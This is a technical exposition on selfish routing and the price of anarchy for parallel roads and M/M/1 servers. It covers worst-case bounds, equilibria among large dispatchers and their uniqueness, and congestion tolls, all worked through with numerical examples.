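1. On a road with half its equilibrium load, the marginal cost is 2a(x/2) + b, which equals the latency at the full load. All roads in use therefore have marginal cost W, and unused roads have at least W. These are the conditions for an optimal split, so halving every load gives the best way to carry traffic λ/2.
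2. Halving the load turns a road's total delay of ax² + bx into ax²/4 + bx/2, which is at least a quarter of the original. The halved split has a total delay of at least Wλ/4.
3. Any split of the full traffic λ has to carry another λ/2. Marginal costs rise with load, so each additional unit adds at least W to the total delay, and the second half adds at least Wλ/2.

Even the best split of λ therefore has a total delay of at least 3/4 of Wλ. In Pigou's example both inequalities are exact.

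Steeper latencies allow larger losses. If the second road takes x⁴ hours, everyone still uses it at equilibrium and still takes an hour. A planner would leave 67% of the drivers on it, and they would need only 12 minutes. The average would fall to 0.465 hours, so the price of anarchy is 2.15. Roughgarden proved that, among all networks with polynomial latencies of a given degree and no negative coefficients, a two-road example of this kind is the worst. The worst-case price of anarchy is 1.63 for degree 2 and 1.90 for degree 3, and it grows without limit as the degree rises. More complicated networks are no worse because they lose time in the same way, when too many users take a route that works well only in moderation.

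Roughgarden and Tardos showed that, however steep the latencies are, the total delay of selfish users is never more than that of an optimal split of twice the traffic. For parallel servers, the proof compares the equilibrium loads x with any split y of 2λ. A server that is at least as busy under y as at equilibrium has a latency of at least W, so its total delay is at least Wy_i ≥ W(y_i − x_i). For a less busy server, W(y_i − x_i) is negative, so the total delay exceeds it. Summing over the servers, the total delay under y is at least W(2λ − λ) = Wλ, which is the total delay at equilibrium.

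This guarantee is weak for queues. In the running example, no split can carry twice the traffic once λ reaches 7, so from that point the theorem puts no limit on the loss from selfish routing.

### A bound for M/M/1 servers

Haviv and Roughgarden found that for M/M/1 servers, at any load below capacity, the cost ratio is at most the number of servers used in the optimal split. In the running example, this bound is 1 up to λ = 3, 2 up to λ = 8 and 3 beyond that. In *On the Price of Anarchy in Unbounded Delay Networks*, Wu and Starobinski also found a price of anarchy of exactly N for N parallel servers, and showed that it holds for servers that share their time among jobs.

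Suppose first that selfish users and the planner use the same m servers, with combined rate S and square roots of rates that add up to R. The total delay is mλ/(S − λ) at equilibrium and R²/(S − λ) − m at the optimum. Dividing one by the other gives

cost ratio = mλ / [mλ − (mS − R²)]

The quantity mS − R² depends only on the servers. It is zero if they are equally fast and positive otherwise.

1. The ratio falls as traffic grows, because mλ grows while mS − R² stays the same. It is therefore highest at the lowest traffic level at which users use all m servers. That level is the slowest server's activation threshold, which equals S − mμ_m.
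2. For a given S and a given slowest rate μ_m, the ratio is highest when R is smallest. The sum of square roots is smallest when the rates are as unequal as possible, so the worst case has one fast server and m − 1 servers that all have the rate μ_m.
3. Multiplying the traffic and every rate by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so take S = 1. The fast server then has the rate 1 − (m − 1)μ_m. Putting these rates into the formula and simplifying, the ratio is at most m exactly when μ_m ≤ 1 − (m − 1)μ_m. This inequality holds because it only says that the slow servers are no faster than the fast one.
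4. If the planner uses more servers than the users do, imagine speeding up each server that only the planner uses, until its rate equals the spare capacity of the servers that the users are on. Users still gain nothing by moving there, so the equilibrium total delay stays the same, while the planner's total delay can only fall. The ratio does not go down. A tiny amount of extra traffic would now make users spread over all m servers, and the first three steps apply.

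The same paper gives a two-server example in which the ratio comes close to the bound. The slow server has a rate of 1 + ε and the fast one a rate of λ + 1 + ε, where ε is a chosen number. With λ = 1000 and ε = 0.1, the rates are 1.1 and 1001.1. If everyone uses the fast server, its spare capacity is 1.1 and jobs take 0.91 s there, exactly as long as a lone job would take at the slow server. Nobody gains by moving, and the system holds 909 jobs on average.

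Moving one job per second to the slow server raises the fast server's spare capacity from 1.1 to 2.1 jobs per second, which nearly halves the latency of the other 999. The moved jobs take 10 s each, but they are too few to matter much. The system now holds 486 jobs on average, and the ratio is 1.87. As λ grows, this ratio tends to 2.1/1.1, or about 1.91.

The new split is not quite optimal, so the true cost ratio is slightly higher. The square-root rule gives a ratio of 1.88 at λ = 1000, which approaches 2 as λ grows. With n servers, moving one job per second to each of the n − 1 slow servers raises the fast server's spare capacity from 1 + ε to n + ε, and the ratio approaches n.

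### The ratio at each traffic level

For the servers of rates 9, 4 and 1, the ratio has a different formula on each stretch between activation thresholds.

| Total traffic λ | Servers in use (users, planner) | Cost ratio | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | no loss |
| 3 to 5 | 1, 2 | λ(13 − λ) / [(9 − λ)(2λ − 1)] | rises to 10/9 |
| 5 to 8 | 2, 2 | 2λ / (2λ − 1) | falls to 16/15 |
| 8 to 11 | 2, 3 | 2λ(14 − λ) / [(13 − λ)(3λ − 6)] | dips slightly, then rises to 11/9 |
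| 11 to 14 | 3, 3 | λ / (λ − 2) | falls towards 7/6 |

The curve has sharp peaks at λ = 5 and λ = 11, where selfish users start using another server. They start late, when moving jobs there already saves a lot of total delay, so the loss begins to shrink at once. The curve has no corner where the planner starts using another server, because marginal costs are equal at that point and the first few jobs sent there save almost nothing. The planner adds a third server at λ = 8, but the ratio keeps falling briefly, to about 1.065 at λ = 8.3, before that server makes a noticeable difference.

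Cominetti and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with affine latencies. Between two neighbouring break points, the ratio rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls and then rises.

For λ above 11, the equilibrium holds 6/(14 − λ) more jobs on average than the optimal split. This gap grows with λ, so users lose more time even as the ratio falls.

| Total traffic λ | Cost ratio | Extra time per job at equilibrium (seconds) |
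|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| 13 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 13.9 | 1.17 | 4.3 |

An operator with a deadline to meet should look at the last column, where the worst traffic is the heaviest.

### Close to capacity

As λ approaches S, the mean number of jobs grows without limit both at equilibrium and at the optimum, but the ratio between them does not tend to 1. Doncel and colleagues give the limit for n servers and small users as

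nS / (√μ₁ + … + √μ_n)²

For the running example, this limit is 3 × 14/36, or 7/6. The formula equals one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the square roots of the rates, so the loss that remains near capacity depends only on how uneven the servers are. The limit applies to small users, but with any fixed number of dispatchers the ratio tends to 1 as load approaches capacity.

In road networks, by contrast, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the ratio tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic whenever latencies are polynomial. If Pigou's two roads carry λ ≥ 1 units of traffic, the ratio is λ/(λ − 1/4), which is 4/3 at λ = 1 but only 1.03 at λ = 10. For any traffic level, some network with affine latencies has a ratio of 4/3, but the ratio in that network approaches 1 as traffic grows.

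The difference lies in the marginal costs. If every road's latency grows like x^p, the constant terms stop mattering in heavy traffic, and each road's marginal cost is about p + 1 times its latency. Users who equalise latencies therefore nearly equalise marginal costs too, as the planner would. At an M/M/1 server the marginal cost is μ/(μ − x)², which is the service rate times the square of the latency. When all servers have the same latency, their marginal costs are proportional to their speeds, 9 to 4 to 1 in the example, and this mismatch is the same at 11 jobs per second as at 13.9.

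The heavy-traffic theorem does not contradict the limit of 7/6, because it assumes that latency is finite at every load, which is not true of M/M/1 servers. Its light-traffic counterpart also applies to M/M/1 servers. If one server is faster than all others when empty, the ratio is exactly 1 until the load reaches the planner's first threshold.

Even on roads, the ratio reaches 1 in the limit only if the latency functions grow steadily. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct three parallel roads with smooth, convex latencies for which the ratio is above 1 at every traffic level. Two of the latencies are a power of x multiplied by a factor that rises and falls with the logarithm of x. As traffic grows, the ratio keeps moving between two values above 1.

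Estimates for real roads are mostly low. In a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with quartic latencies and traffic between 528 pairs of places, the same authors find a ratio of exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour. At a typical 360,000 trips per hour it is about 1.005, although the worst case for quartic latencies is 2.15. They also cite a study of commuting students in Singapore that gives an upper estimate of 11% to 22% for the loss. These figures do not carry over to servers near capacity, because travel time in such a road model stays finite however many cars use the road.

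Job sizes also matter when servers take jobs in order of arrival. The next table shows the cost ratio for the three servers just before users start using the slow one, and its limit as load approaches capacity.

| Job sizes | Ratio when the slow server opens | Limit near capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (c = 0) | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Exponential (c = 1) | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Very uneven (c = 2) | 1.08 | 1.17 |

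The limit is the same in all three rows because, close to capacity, latency at each server is about (1 + c²)/2 times 1/(μ − x), and the common factor cancels. The peak is highest for identical jobs. Their latency stays low until a server is nearly full and then climbs steeply, much as on Pigou's road with x⁴, so users start using the slow server especially late. With very uneven jobs, the ratio keeps rising after users start using the slow server. It is 1.14 at λ = 13 and highest in the heaviest traffic. Wu and Starobinski also study heavy load for general service-time distributions, and Stidham (2014) studies it for networks of queues in *The Price of Anarchy for a Network of Queues in Heavy Traffic*.

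### Does the worst case mislead?

By Haviv and Roughgarden's theorem, a site with 1,000 servers could have jobs that take 1,000 times as long as necessary. Doncel and colleagues argue that such figures are far too pessimistic. An operator doesn't control the traffic but does know the servers, so they propose taking the worst case over traffic levels only, for the servers at hand. They work this out for sites with two speeds of server. If there are s slow servers for every fast one, and a fast server is β times as fast as a slow one, their formula for small users simplifies to

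inefficiency = (1 + s)(1 + √β) / (1 + √β + 2s)

The site reaches this value at the traffic level where users are about to start using the slow servers. The value depends only on the two proportions, not on the number of servers or their absolute speeds.

| Speed of fast servers relative to slow | 1 slow per fast | 3 slow per fast | 10 slow per fast | Very many slow per fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
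| 2 times | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.21 |
| 4 times | 1.20 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 10 times | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 2.08 |
| 100 times | 1.69 | 2.59 | 3.90 | 5.50 |

The ratio approaches its theoretical maximum only when one server is enormously faster than the rest. With 1,000 servers, the fast one must be about 4 million times as fast as the others for the ratio to reach 500, half the maximum. No operator buys machines like that, and the argument of Doncel and colleagues is convincing on this point.

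They go further and write that selfish routing is almost always as efficient as central routing. Their formula does not support that for small users. At one of their example sites, which has 100 servers of rate 100 and 300 of rate 10, the inefficiency with small users reaches 1.64 when the system is 69% busy. The ratios near 1 that they plot for this site are for two and five dispatchers. For an infinite number of dispatchers, they rely on a graph for 1,000 servers on which the ratio climbs to several hundred, and a ratio of 2 is hard to tell from 1 on that scale.

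Contrary to common belief, the cost ratio is not always highest in heavy traffic. With one server of rate 4 and ten of rate 1, selfish users leave the ten slow servers idle until traffic reaches 3 jobs per second, or 21% of total capacity, and the ratio peaks there at 1.43. The peak can come at even lighter traffic if all the servers are nearly equally fast, but then selfish routing does almost no harm.

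Doncel and colleagues could prove where the worst traffic level lies only for sites with two server speeds. Based on numerical experiments, they conjecture that for any other site, some two-speed site with the same number of servers has a higher inefficiency. In the running example, the inefficiency is 11/9, and it would rise to 1.5 if the middle server slowed from 4 to 1, leaving rates of 9, 1 and 1.

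The last column of the table holds for any mix of speeds, without the conjecture. For M/M/1 servers, Roughgarden calculated the price of anarchy when the total traffic never exceeds some limit r, and r is below the rate u of the slowest server. It is

½ [1 + √(u / (u − r))]

This is 1.21 if r is half of u, 2.08 if r is 90% of u, and grows without bound as r approaches u. Taken literally, the condition is very restrictive. In the running example, it would keep total traffic below 1 job per second, where the loss is zero anyway.

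But the calculation depends only on the fraction of capacity that each active server has spare at equilibrium. If that fraction is at least φ, the cost ratio is at most ½(1 + 1/√φ). While some server is idle, every active server has at least as much spare capacity as the idle server's rate, because otherwise users would move to the idle server. So φ is at least 1/β, where β is now the speed of the fastest server relative to the slowest, and the cost ratio is at most ½(1 + √β). Once every server is in use, the ratio only falls as traffic grows, by the first step of Haviv and Roughgarden's proof, so the bound holds at every traffic level.

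For someone who runs servers, this bound is much more useful than the one equal to the number of servers. If the fastest server is twice as fast as the slowest, selfish routing increases the average delay by at most 21%, whether there are ten servers or 100,000. If it is four times as fast, the limit is 50%.

### Servers with different costs per second

All these bounds assume that the cost per second is the same at every server. Altman and colleagues let it differ between servers, for example because their owners charge different prices, and let users minimise cost instead of time. The price of anarchy is then unbounded, even with two servers.

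Their construction uses one cheap server that is only just fast enough for all the traffic. Users send 1 job per second. The cheap server can process 1.01 jobs per second and costs 0.00505 for each second a job spends there. The expensive server can process 1 job per second and costs 1 for each second. If everyone uses the cheap server, each job takes 100 s and costs 0.505. A lone job at the expensive server would take 1 s but cost 1, so everyone stays at the cheap server.

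The planner would send 5.7% of the jobs to the expensive server. This would raise the cheap server's spare capacity from 0.01 to 0.067 and cut the time a job spends there to 15 s. The average cost per job would fall from 0.505 to 0.13, so selfish routing costs 3.8 times as much as the planner's routing.

Now suppose the cheap server's rate falls towards 1 and its cost per second falls in step, so that a job there still costs users about 0.5 and they still prefer it. Its queue grows, but the planner can shorten it by moving fewer and fewer jobs. The planner's average cost tends to zero, while the users' stays at about 0.5. At a rate of 1.0001, the users' average cost is already 36 times the planner's.

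## A few large dispatchers instead of many small users

In many systems, a few programs, called *dispatchers*, route the jobs of thousands of users. Each dispatcher routes a sizeable share of the traffic and minimises the average latency of its own jobs. When it sends a job to a busy server, that job delays others there, including some of the dispatcher's own. A dispatcher therefore takes into account some of the delay that small users ignore.

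### What a dispatcher equalises

Suppose K dispatchers share the servers, and each has a fixed amount of traffic to place. A dispatcher knows the service rates and takes the other dispatchers' loads as given. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are its own loads on the three servers, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the total loads, it minimises

a₁ℓ₁(x₁) + a₂ℓ₂(x₂) + a₃ℓ₃(x₃)

At a Nash equilibrium, no dispatcher can lower this sum by changing its own split. Game theorists call this an atomic splittable congestion game because each player is large enough to affect congestion (atomic) and can divide its traffic (splittable). Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993), in *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, analysed it for users who split their traffic among parallel communication links.

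The planner's marginal cost, ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), counts the delay that an added job causes to all x jobs per second at the server. A dispatcher that sends a of those jobs counts only the delay to its own, so its *own marginal cost* there is

ℓ(x) + aℓ′(x)

At equilibrium, a dispatcher's own marginal cost is the same at every server it uses, and every server it avoids has a latency at least that high.

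For an M/M/1 server with latency W, the derivative of latency with respect to load is W², so a dispatcher that sends jobs there at rate a has marginal cost W(1 + aW). The dispatcher compares servers by this marginal cost. By Little's law, aW is the average number of its own jobs at the server. This number is practically zero for a small user, who therefore compares servers by latency alone.

When K dispatchers have equal traffic, each supplies x/K of a server's load, and their common condition is that

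(1 − 1/K) × latency + (1/K) × marginal cost

is the same at all active servers. A single dispatcher equalises marginal cost and produces the optimal split, because every job that it delays is its own. As K grows, the weight on marginal cost shrinks to zero and the split approaches the small-user equilibrium. Ayesta, Brun and Prabhu (2011), in *Price of Anarchy in Non-Cooperative Load Balancing Games*, express the same result through a potential. The equilibrium loads of equal dispatchers minimise D/K + (1 − 1/K)Φ, where D is the total delay that a planner minimises and Φ is the potential that small users minimise.

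### Two servers and K equal dispatchers

Take the servers of rates 9 and 4. At low traffic every dispatcher uses only the fast one. The middle server becomes attractive when a dispatcher's own marginal cost at the fast server reaches 1/4 of a second. If d is the fast server's spare capacity, its load is 9 − d and each dispatcher supplies (9 − d)/K of it, so this happens when

1/d + (9 − d)/(Kd²) = 1/4

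Multiplying out gives Kd² − 4(K − 1)d − 36 = 0. For K = 1 the positive solution is d = 6, so the threshold is 9 − 6 = 3, the planner's value. For K = 2 it is d = 5.36, and the threshold rises to 3.64. The table also shows when the dispatchers start using a third server of rate 1, and how they split 8 jobs per second, which is too little traffic for them to use that server.

| Equal dispatchers | Middle server joins at | Slow server joins at | Loads at λ = 8 | Average latency at λ = 8 (seconds) |
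|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner) | 3 | 8 | 6, 2 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 8.93 | 6.08, 1.92 | 0.376 |
| 5 | 4.28 | 9.82 | 6.22, 1.78 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 4.58 | 10.27 | 6.32, 1.68 | 0.385 |
| 100 | 4.95 | 10.90 | 6.48, 1.52 | 0.398 |
| Small users | 5 | 11 | 6.5, 1.5 | 0.400 |

At λ = 8, two dispatchers lose 0.2% compared with the planner, while small users lose 6.7%. Ayesta and colleagues prove that with equal dispatchers, the set of active servers never grows as K rises. For servers of two speeds, Doncel and colleagues give the threshold in closed form for any K, and their formula reproduces the middle column above.

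### Why there is only one equilibrium

If total traffic is below total capacity, an equilibrium exists because each dispatcher's total delay is a convex function of its own split, and small changes in the others' splits change its best reply only slightly. Orda and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that there is a combination of splits in which each dispatcher's split is a best reply to the others'.

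Their uniqueness proof for parallel links also covers dispatchers of unequal size. It requires each dispatcher's marginal cost ℓ(x) + aℓ′(x) to rise with its own load a and with the total load x. Suppose there were two equilibria, and some servers were busier in the second than in the first.

1. Take a dispatcher whose common own marginal cost is no higher on Tuesday. The extra load on the busier servers pushes its marginal cost there up, so it can't be sending more to any of them than it did on Monday.
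2. Take a dispatcher whose common own marginal cost is higher on Tuesday. At every server that is not busier, it must send at least as much as before, or its marginal cost there would not have risen. Its total traffic is fixed, so it sends no more than before to the busier servers as a group.
3. No dispatcher therefore sends more to the busier group on Tuesday, so that group cannot be busier.

The loads are the same on both days. Given those loads, the amount that a dispatcher sends to each server depends only on its marginal cost, which is the same at every server it uses, and its total traffic determines that cost. Each dispatcher's split is therefore unique, whereas with small users only the loads are unique.

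The proof needs convexity because a dispatcher's own marginal cost includes the slope of the latency curve. As other dispatchers add traffic to a server, this marginal cost changes at the rate ℓ′ + aℓ″, where a is the dispatcher's own load there. For small users a is zero, so it is enough that latency rises. Without convexity, the latency curve could flatten so sharply that a dispatcher with a large load would find a server more attractive after others had joined it. In the earlier example of two identical servers whose latency curve bends from steep to nearly flat, a single dispatcher has two optimal splits, so even the game with K = 1 has more than one equilibrium.

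### Rosen's condition and its limits

J. B. Rosen had already proved a more general result in 1965, that a game has only one equilibrium if the players' costs satisfy a condition called *diagonal strict convexity*. Shimkin (2007), in *A Survey of Uniqueness Results for Selfish Routing*, states the condition for routing. Each dispatcher has a fixed positive weight. For any change from one combination of splits to another, the products of each dispatcher's weight, its change in marginal cost and its change in load at each server must add up to a positive number. If both combinations were equilibria, no dispatcher would gain by moving from either towards the other, so the sum could not be positive.

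For two dispatchers and M/M/1 servers, the condition holds if their combined traffic is below the service rate of every server, which is 1 job per second in the running example. Near capacity it fails for any choice of weights. Suppose one dispatcher supplies nearly all the load on an almost full server. If it adds a little traffic while the other dispatcher removes twice as much, the server becomes less busy, and the first dispatcher's marginal cost falls although its own load has risen. Rosen's theorem is then inconclusive, so Orda and colleagues needed a proof that uses the parallel layout.

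Harks (2026), in *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, determines exactly which latency functions guarantee one equilibrium for n players whatever splits are open to them, including routes through any network. Besides a strictly rising marginal cost, the functions must satisfy

xℓ″(x) ≤ [2(n + 1)/(n − 1)] ℓ′(x)

For two players and latency x^m, the inequality allows m up to 7, the same limit that the 1993 paper found with Rosen's condition. If a family of latency functions violates the inequality and contains all rescaled and shifted copies of its members, some network with latencies from that family has more than one equilibrium. For an M/M/1 server, the inequality becomes x ≤ μ(n + 1)/(2n). With two dispatchers, it holds only while the server is at most 75% busy, and with five, only up to 60%. For busier servers, uniqueness depends on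 the servers being parallel.

In other networks, the equilibrium may not be unique. Orda and colleagues construct two equilibria for two users on a four-node network, but prove that users with equal traffic and the same endpoints have only one equilibrium on any network. Shimkin reports that, if latencies are convex and may differ between users, the only networks with one origin and one destination that guarantee uniqueness are parallel links, a few close variants, and chains of these.

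Real dispatchers may also face restrictions, such as a cap on what one customer may send to a group of servers. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, proves that the equilibrium is still unique if the caps have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a server to a larger group raises the cap by no more than adding it to a smaller one. This settles an open question, but the theorem assumes that latency is finite at every load, so it does not directly cover M/M/1 servers.

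Uniqueness does not imply that dispatchers will reach the equilibrium. Orda and colleagues prove that they do in one case, when two dispatchers share two links and take turns choosing their best split of traffic.

### Dispatchers of different sizes

Suppose two dispatchers send 6 and 2 jobs per second instead of 4 each, and both use the fast and middle servers. Their loads on each server add up to its total load x, so adding their two equilibrium conditions shows that 2ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x) must be equal at both servers. This condition does not depend on how the jobs are divided between the dispatchers, so the loads on the fast and middle servers are still 6.08 and 1.92.

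The two dispatchers' jobs do not take equally long, however. The smaller dispatcher sends 86% of its jobs to the fast server and averages 0.362 s, while the larger one sends 73% there and averages 0.380 s. The larger dispatcher has more jobs at the fast server that a longer queue would delay, so it moves more of them to the middle server, and the smaller dispatcher benefits from the shorter queue.

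If the smaller dispatcher handles less than about 1.17 jobs per second, it stops using the middle server. The larger dispatcher then controls nearly all the traffic, and the split moves towards the optimum. With 7.2 and 0.8 jobs per second, the average latency over all jobs is 0.3753 s, compared with 0.3757 s for equal dispatchers.

Ayesta and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. For a given total traffic and number of dispatchers, equal shares produce the highest total delay. Their proof moves traffic from the largest dispatchers to the smallest. If these dispatchers all use the same servers, the loads do not change. Otherwise, load shifts towards the servers that the smallest dispatchers use, and total delay rises. Reaching equal shares takes at most K such steps. The worst case can therefore be found by studying equal shares, the one case that formulas can handle.

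The same effect appears when one dispatcher shares the servers with small users, a mixture that Shimkin also discusses. Suppose a dispatcher controls half of the 8 jobs per second and small users send the rest. All the small users choose the fast server, and the dispatcher sends 1.64 of its 4 jobs per second to the middle server. The average latency is 0.388 s, about halfway between the planner's 0.375 s and the 0.4 s when all users are small. The dispatcher's jobs average 0.397 s, while the small users' jobs average 0.379 s.

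A dispatcher's size also affects which servers it uses. If latencies are convex and the same for every dispatcher, one with more traffic sends at least as much to every server as a smaller one does. If the servers are M/M/1, each dispatcher also sends at least as much to a faster server as to a slower one. Orda and colleagues prove both results and give an example with other latency functions in which the second fails. The more traffic a dispatcher has, the more it favors servers whose latency rises slowly over those whose latency is low.

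Kishor and Niyogi compare the equilibrium of dispatchers of any size with the planner's split, which gives every active server the same ratio of spare capacity to √μ. At equilibrium, this ratio stays the same or rises from each active server to the next slower one. For two equal dispatchers at λ = 8, it is 0.97 at the fast server and 1.04 at the middle one, compared with 1 at both under the planner's split.

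It follows that the dispatchers use only servers that the planner also uses, and sometimes fewer. For any k, the k fastest servers together carry at least as much traffic as the planner would give them. However, a server of intermediate speed that the dispatchers use can carry less than it would under the optimal split.

In the earlier example from the same paper, with servers of rates 8.5 and 0.6 and a loss of 0.396%, two dispatchers send 3.25 jobs per second each. If both use only the fast server, its spare capacity is 2 jobs per second, and one more job there adds 1/2 + 3.25/4 = 1.31 s to the total delay of its dispatcher's jobs. A job sent to the empty slow server would add 1.67 s, so neither dispatcher uses that server. The planner would send it only 0.054 jobs per second.

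The exact formulas, including the thresholds in the table, require equal dispatchers, as do the single potential and the proof that the active set never grows with K. Kishor and Niyogi also restrict their uniqueness theorem to equal dispatchers, and prove only that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all of them choose the same split. The 1993 theorem rules out any other equilibria.

### The worst case for K dispatchers

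Ayesta and colleagues bound the price of anarchy for K dispatchers and any number of servers from two upwards:

K/(2√K − 1) ≤ price of anarchy ≤ √K

The lower and upper limits on the price of anarchy are 1.09 and 1.41 for two dispatchers, and 5.3 and 10 for 100 dispatchers. The upper limit comes from comparing servers one by one. At each server the planner uses, the equilibrium holds at most √K times as many jobs as the optimal split, where K is the number of dispatchers. The model allows a different cost per second at each server. In that setting the price of anarchy is unbounded for small users, but limiting the number of dispatchers is enough to limit the loss.

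Doncel and colleagues prove that the lower limit is also the exact worst case when there are very many servers, they have two speeds, and they all cost the same per second. The following example shows where the formula comes from. Four dispatchers each send 90 jobs per second. One server has a rate of 370, and there are so many servers of rate 1 that a job sent to them hardly ever waits and takes about 1 s. If all 360 jobs per second go to the fast server, its spare capacity is 10 jobs per second. One more job there adds 0.1 + 90/100 = 1 s to its dispatcher's total response time, the same as at a slow server, so no dispatcher gains by moving jobs. The system holds 36 jobs on average.

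However, the additional job adds 3.7 s to the total time that all dispatchers' jobs spend in the system. A planner would move about 9.2 jobs per second to the slow servers, which would almost double the fast server's spare capacity and reduce the average number of jobs in the system to 27.5. The average at equilibrium is 1.31 times as high. If the fast server's spare capacity at equilibrium increases and its rate grows roughly with the square of that spare capacity, this ratio approaches 4/3, which is K/(2√K − 1) for K = 4.

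With two server speeds, the price of anarchy is also at most the number of servers, as it is for small users. Doncel and colleagues calculate that this limit is lower than the one that depends on K, the number of dispatchers, only when K is more than about four times the square of the number of servers. For 1,000 servers, that is about 4 million dispatchers. A data centre usually has few dispatchers and many servers, so the limit that depends on K is the relevant one.

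Actual losses are usually smaller still. For two server speeds, the same paper proves that as traffic increases, the ratio stays at 1 until the planner starts using the slower servers, rises until the dispatchers also start using them, and then falls. With more than two speeds, the authors observed a peak each time the dispatchers began to use another class of servers, and proved that the ratio falls as traffic increases whenever the dispatchers and the planner use the same servers. In one of their examples, a site with 800 servers of four speeds, the ratio stays below 1.07 with either two or five dispatchers.

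In the running example, the peaks with two dispatchers are 1.012 at λ = 3.64 and 1.011 at λ = 8.93. With five dispatchers, they are 1.046 at λ = 4.28 and 1.051 at λ = 9.82. With many small users, they are 1.11 and 1.22.

### Close to capacity

For any fixed number of equal dispatchers, Doncel and colleagues prove that the cost ratio tends to 1 as total traffic approaches total capacity. The ratio is highest when dispatchers have equal shares of the traffic, so it also tends to 1 when their shares are unequal. With small users, the ratio in the running example tends to 7/6 instead.

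A dispatcher's own marginal cost, W(1 + aW), explains the difference. As a server fills up, aW, the number of the dispatcher's own jobs there, grows without limit and the 1 becomes negligible. Equal dispatchers then equalise xW²/K across servers. Because x is almost equal to μ on a nearly full server, this is nearly proportional to the planner's marginal cost, μW², so the dispatchers end up close to the optimal split. But if traffic stays fixed while K grows, each dispatcher's share of the jobs at a server shrinks to nothing, and its marginal cost approaches W.

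The limiting cost ratio depends on which limit is taken first. If traffic approaches capacity with K fixed, the ratio tends to 1, and it stays at 1 if K then grows. If K grows first, the ratio approaches its value for small users, which tends to 7/6 as traffic approaches capacity. The table shows the cost ratio for the three servers.

| Equal dispatchers | λ = 13 | λ = 13.9 | λ = 13.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
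| 10 | 1.017 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 1.120 | 1.018 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1.173 | 1.112 | 1.018 |
| Small users | 1.182 | 1.168 | 1.167 |

With ten times as many dispatchers, the remaining capacity must be ten times smaller for the ratio to fall to the same level. Ten dispatchers come within 2% of the optimum at λ = 13, when jobs take about 2.6 s on average. A thousand dispatchers come that close only at λ = 13.99, when the average job takes more than four minutes. At any traffic level that customers would tolerate, the loss with so many dispatchers should therefore be roughly the same as with many small users.

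## Tolls and other ways to bring users to the optimal split

Small users overload the fast servers because they ignore the delay they cause to others. At an M/M/1 server with load x, one more job delays the others by a total of x/(μ − x)² seconds. If the operator charges each job a toll equal to that delay, a user's own delay plus the toll equals the total delay the job adds, so users settle at the optimal split. The idea goes back to Pigou. Roughgarden and Tardos state the general version, that the right toll is xℓ′(x) in any network where xℓ(x) is convex on every link, with ℓ(x) the delay at load x.

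A toll of half a second means the amount of money that a user would pay to save half a second. At λ = 8, the tolls at the optimal split are:

| Server | Load | Latency (seconds) | Toll (seconds) | Latency plus toll (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

No user gains by switching servers, and this split is the only equilibrium because latency plus toll still rises with load at every server. If users returned to the old loads of 6.5 and 1.5 with these tolls in place, latency plus toll would be 1.07 s at the fast server and 0.90 s at the middle one, so users would move back to the optimal split.

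Since every job must use some server, only the differences between tolls affect the split. The operator could charge a toll of 0.17 s at the fast server and nothing elsewhere. Delay plus toll would then be 0.5 s at both active servers and 1 s at the slow server, so jobs would still avoid the slow one.

### When traffic changes

A fixed toll is right for only one traffic level. Suppose the operator leaves the toll of 0.17 s in place while traffic falls from 8 to 4 jobs per second. One job in four then goes to the middle server, and the average latency is 0.208 s, compared with 0.200 s without a toll and 0.194 s under the optimal split. If traffic instead rises to 11 jobs per second, the toll is too small. It lowers the average latency from 1 s to 0.94 s, while the optimal split would give 0.82 s.

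The operator can avoid this by making the toll depend on the load. The expression x/(μ − x)² is the average number of jobs present multiplied by the latency. At the fast server, this is 2 × 0.33 s. A server can measure both quantities, so it can set its own toll without knowing the total traffic or even its own service rate.

*Joint Network-and-Server Congestion in Multi-Source Traffic Allocation* (Sarkar and Krishnamachari, 2026) builds a routing method on this principle. Each server computes a price from its own load and broadcasts it, and each traffic source works out its best split at those prices. The sources all move by a common step, because a server could overload if they all shifted traffic to it at once. If the process settles at a split that keeps every server stable, that split is optimal. It is less certain that the process always settles, since the evidence is numerical and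 covers only constant traffic.

The measured toll also relies on the M/M/1 formula. If servers take jobs in order of arrival, the delay a job causes is (1 + c²)/2 times x/(μ − x)², where c is the coefficient of variation of the service times. If all jobs take the same time, this factor is one half, so an operator using the M/M/1 formula would charge double the correct toll.

### Who gets the money

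The tolls in the table raise every user's cost from 0.4 s to 1 s. Even the single toll of 0.17 s raises it to 0.5 s. The queues are shorter, but users are worse off than before if the toll money is not returned to them.

This happens with any fixed tolls on parallel servers. In the optimal split, at least one active server has a latency no lower than the selfish latency W, since otherwise the servers together would carry less traffic than at equilibrium. The tolls make latency plus toll the same for all users, so everyone bears at least W. On Pigou's two roads, a toll worth half an hour on the second road sends half the drivers to each, and everyone bears an hour in driving time and toll together, as before.

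Refunding the toll revenue solves the problem. At λ = 8, the toll of 0.17 s raises the equivalent of 1 s of delay per second. Divided equally among the 8 jobs that arrive each second, this returns 0.125 s to each and leaves every user with a cost of 0.375 s, less than the 0.4 s at equilibrium. The toll also removes the unfairness of the optimal split, because users of the middle server wait longer but pay nothing. The refund must be the same at every server, because if users of the fast server got their own tolls back, the toll would give them no reason to switch.

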